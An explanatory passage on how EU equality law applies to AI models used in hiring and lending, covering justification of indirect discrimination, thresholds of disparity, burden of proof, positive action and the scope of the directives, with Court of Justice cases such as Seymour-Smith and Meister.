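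An employer using the earlier model, which penalises career breaks and so advances 20% of women and 28% of men, might have a legitimate aim, such as finding people with up-to-date skills. It would still have to show that the penalty helps to identify them and that a less harmful method, such as asking about recent skills, would not work as well. In the United States, the claimant has to prove that a better alternative exists.

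The directives don't specify how large a disadvantage must be. In *Seymour-Smith* (1999), the Court of Justice considered a British rule that protected workers from unfair dismissal only after two years in a job. In 1985, 77.4% of men and 68.9% of women met the requirement, a ratio of 0.89. The Court said this difference didn't appear large enough, but that a smaller one could count if it persisted for a long time. A ratio of 0.71 would be stronger evidence, though no European rule makes either figure decisive.

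If a rejected applicant can establish facts that suggest discrimination, the employer has to prove that it didn't discriminate. But applicants rarely have such facts. In *Meister* (2012), a software developer of Russian origin was rejected twice for the same job and asked whether the company had hired someone else. The Court of Justice ruled that she had no right to that information, although a court could consider the company's refusal to disclose anything. An applicant rejected by a language model would face the same difficulty, because the explanation they could request under the AI Act would cover their own case but not how the model treated other applicants.

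A model that favours women or minorities can also break EU law. In *Marschall* (1997) and *Abrahamsson* (2000), the EU Court of Justice allowed public employers to prefer women only if the candidates had equal or nearly equal qualifications and each person was assessed objectively. A hidden preference that the employer never chose, like those found in several résumé audits, would not meet these conditions.

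Protection also varies with the kind of decision. EU law forbids racial discrimination in employment, education and services such as loans, and sex discrimination in employment and services. The directive on age, disability, religion and sexual orientation covers employment and vocational training, which the Court has treated as including most university courses, but it does not cover loans. A mortgage model that put older borrowers at a disadvantage would therefore not break the equality directives, although it might break national law.
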